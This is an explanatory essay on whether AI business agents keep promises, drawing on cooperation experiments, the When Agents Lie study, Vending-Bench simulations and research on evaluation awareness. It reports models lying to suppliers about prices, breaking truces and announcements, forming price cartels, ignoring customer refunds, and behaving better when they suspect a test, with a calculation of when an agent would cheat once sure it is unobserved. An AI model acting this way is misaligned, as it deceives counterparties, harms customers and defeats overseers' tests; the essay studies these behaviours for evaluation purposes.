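Cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed every round, and it fell further when the models had extra information about their partners. One reason is that players had little incentive to build a good record, because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions also defected at least half the time in the first round, before anyone had a record.

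This poor result for shared records conflicts with the success of gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where the players were copies of one model and read messages about each other. The *CoopEval* players were a mixture of models and saw only lists of past actions. Either difference could explain why the results differ. An owner who plans to rely on a shared record should therefore test the agent with that record and with the kinds of partner it will meet.

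Mediation and contracts did better, and neither requires the agents to meet again. A mediator can, for example, cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. With the running example's payoffs, an agent whose partner has delegated gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If its partner has not delegated, the mediator defects for it, which the agent would have done anyway, so delegating never leaves it worse off.

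A contract can work the same way. Suppose each agent that defects must transfer 1.5 points to the other. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating with it. An agent that cooperates with a defector receives 1.5, more than the 1 it would earn by also defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does.

For the cafés, a contract can therefore deter cheating in the last week, when the threat of lost business is useless. As with a bond, though, the owner needs proof to collect the payment.

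The models wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. In the trust game, most models' proposals did this only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, since every player could vote for it.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation yields, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. An owner should read the terms before letting an agent accept them.

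The final column of the table is encouraging because, with repetition, models that could cooperate with each other earned more and took over the market. Without any arrangement, competition favoured cheats, and the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. However, the simulation only changed how common six existing models were. A developer that trains a new model to earn more might get one that practises extortion, which the simulation could not have produced. And an owner who hires an agent today gets today's mixture of partners, with an average nearer 0.59 than 0.99.

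### Whether the agent means what it announces

Whether an agent keeps its promises needs a separate test. In their ICML paper *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, heard their announcements and then chose what to do. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it saw those ratings before writing its next plan.

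Comparing the three steps shows whether an agent that broke its announcement had already planned to break it. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in groups where every agent ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (five people split a bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar (fun only if fewer than half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
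| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing empties a lake) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (all lose if nobody volunteers) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods (players pay into a shared pool) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Where announcements were least reliable, the agents had already planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, had planned to break only 4.5% of them, and mostly changed its choice after hearing the others.

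No model was honest or dishonest throughout. Llama was the most reliable of the three with the fishing lake and the least reliable with the shared pool. Honest behavior in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of honesty in another, so the owner should test the agent separately on orders, invoices and supplier emails.

An agent can also break its announcement without betraying the others. In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish is worth $5 more to the diner who orders it and adds $6 to the bill, of which that diner pays only $1.20. Everyone is tempted to order it, though each earns $3 if all choose the cheap dish and $2 if all choose the expensive one. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they broke nearly every announcement and still earned almost the full $3 each.

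Experience made some agents more truthful without making them more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but it still earned about $2 because it kept ordering the expensive dish, which it now announced truthfully. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. By then GPT-5.2 was earning about what players get if nobody contributes, while Claude's earnings had risen from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5.

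Mixing models produced large differences. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged $0.02 a round in the diner's dilemma, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. A single Claude agent among four Llamas averaged $5.99. The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as binding, while the other two models did not.

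The experiment cannot show whether a longer future would have kept the agents honest. Their instructions didn't state the number of rounds or the chance of another one, so δ has no definite value. The instructions also asked for the planned action and the planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. And a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision. The method is still useful to the café owner, who can compare the agent's notes, its emails to the supplier and the orders it places.

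A test should also include an honest mistake by the other side. Akata and colleagues (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that one bad round was enough to make GPT-4 defect for the rest of a fixed-length game. An agent that behaved this way would stop working with a good supplier after one misprinted invoice.

### A simulated year of rival businesses

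The Vending-Bench simulations are closer to the ordering agent's real work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages over a simulated year and can use notes and reminders. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email and stocks its vending machine. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Under its instructions, only its bank balance after one year counts.

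In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade and agree on prices, but each has its own score. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed there in July 2026. According to TechFeed, they knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms for them.

TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also ignored refund requests, reasoning in one run that this would save money because it saw no clear penalty.

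*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a price truce that GPT-5.6 Sol broke. The agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and cut its own price to $2.14, and Sol complained to the management about the cut.

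Matching the price was a weak punishment. If the cheapest seller gets all the sales and sellers with equal prices share them equally, Sol gained about 42 cents for every bottle sold at the location by undercutting for one day. Once all three sellers charged $2.14, Sol lost only a third of a cent per bottle compared with the agreed price. At that rate, the punishment would take 127 days to cancel the gain.

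Keeping this truce would have meant higher prices for customers. Breaking a truce is evidence of how an agent treats promises to rivals, but the café owner should not infer from it how the agent would treat a client. The unpaid refunds are more relevant to the owner's concern.

Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the September 2026 runs and found that it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

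Grok 4.7 lied in a similar way. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to go down to $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

### Applying the checks to Vending-Bench

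The conditions favoring honesty were much weaker than a year of trade with memory and email would suggest, and they differed between the people and agents a model dealt with.

| | Suppliers | Customers | Rival agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they detect cheating? | Rarely, since they cannot see another supplier's prices | Yes, when no refund arrives | Yes, from the prices on the machine |
| Can they punish it? | They can refuse to sell, but the agent can find another supplier | Hardly | They can cut their prices |
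| Does the record last beyond the year? | No | No | No |

The false quote for soda fails the first check, which compares the gain with the loss. The lie saved 35 cents a can. If the new supplier had seen through it and refused to deal, Opus 5.5 could have kept buying at $1.35.

Poor detection explains the agents' lies better than the known ending does. Every dollar counts equally until the last day and nothing counts afterwards, so the theory predicts the worst conduct near the end. But Opus 5.5 lied about soda on day 6, when a good relationship with a supplier could still have paid off for almost a year. It invented another price history on day 200, and Grok's false quote came on day 303. Andon Labs could test this explanation by letting suppliers verify each other's quotes. If the lies continued, the model would be lying without regard to the incentives, and better detection alone would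 not make it honest.

Customers detected the missing refunds but could do little about them. According to Andon Labs, sales depend on factors such as the price, the weather and the season. If refusing a refund does not reduce later sales, the agent loses no future business by refusing it. Management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened, so its punishments were not credible.

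A model's record can also be a poor guide to its successor's behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer price cartels than with earlier Claude models and none of the deception those models had shown. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back. Earlier GPT models had scored well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. An owner should repeat the tests after every update.

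Opus 5.5's behaviour also shows why one test of honesty is not enough. It refused to collude even though a cartel can raise profits and it had been told to maximise them, so it was not simply following the incentives. But it lied to suppliers for a few cents a can. Such an agent is neither an opportunist nor unconditionally honest, so its owner has to find out what it does in each kind of dealing.

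### Whether dishonesty paid

Refusing refunds saved very little money. Over the six July games, GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers $655, about $108 a game more than Opus 5. That difference is roughly 1.5% of Sol's result of about $7,400, which still put it first, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

The lie about soda got Opus 5.5 a discount on that one purchase, although it might have got part of the discount by bargaining honestly. Whether lying pays over a whole year is less clear. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance when models ran the business alone, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, averaged $14,428. A model can therefore succeed without lying, but the more capable models may earn more for other reasons, so we can't tell from the ranking how much honesty reduces earnings.

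Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 doesn't settle the question either. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and its average balance fell from $11,182 to $9,235, but both balances come from runs without rivals, where there was nobody to collude with.

A direct test is to run the same model with and without an instruction never to make false statements to suppliers, and compare the balances. A year of Vending-Bench costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, so 20 runs of each version would cost about $4,200. If the instruction didn't reduce the agent's balance, the owner could simply require honesty. If it reduced the balance substantially, the owner would know how much gain from false statements the audits and penalties have to offset.

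### Agents that suspect a test

The agent may realise that it is being tested, which would weaken all these tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, internal signs linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a particular choice it made, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

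*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect in a small experiment. It gave models a task that had a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated about as often either way (57% and 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a single kind of task, but the change in Fable 5.2 is large.

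Repeated-game theory explains why even a faint suspicion matters. Let p be the chance, in the agent's estimate, that it is in a test where the owner sees everything. If the owner otherwise detects 1% of overcharges, the agent should expect to be caught with probability

p + (1 − p) × 0.01

At δ = 0.95, cheating in the running example stops being worthwhile when this reaches 5.3%, which happens when p is about 4.3%. An opportunist that is 96% sure the job is real would therefore come close to behaving honestly throughout the test, but it would cheat once it was certain.

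Suspicion can distort a test in other ways. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. A model that believes its customers are invented may also see no harm in refusing them refunds, but might treat real customers better.

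Testing agents in real businesses would avoid some of these problems. Agents run such businesses in Andon Labs' newer Make Me a Million-Bench, but several of the first businesses had made no more than four sales each, which is too few to show how an agent treats a returning customer.

The owner can repeat peralice's comparison by running the same job with and without a sentence that calls it a test. If the agent behaves better with the sentence, its results in other tests probably overstate how well it behaves in real work. If nothing changes, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times. Tests hidden among real orders are harder to spot, and an agent that knows about them has to treat any order as a possible test. But the owner can hide only tests that look like ordinary work, so hidden tests cannot show how the agent would behave with real control of the bank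 account.
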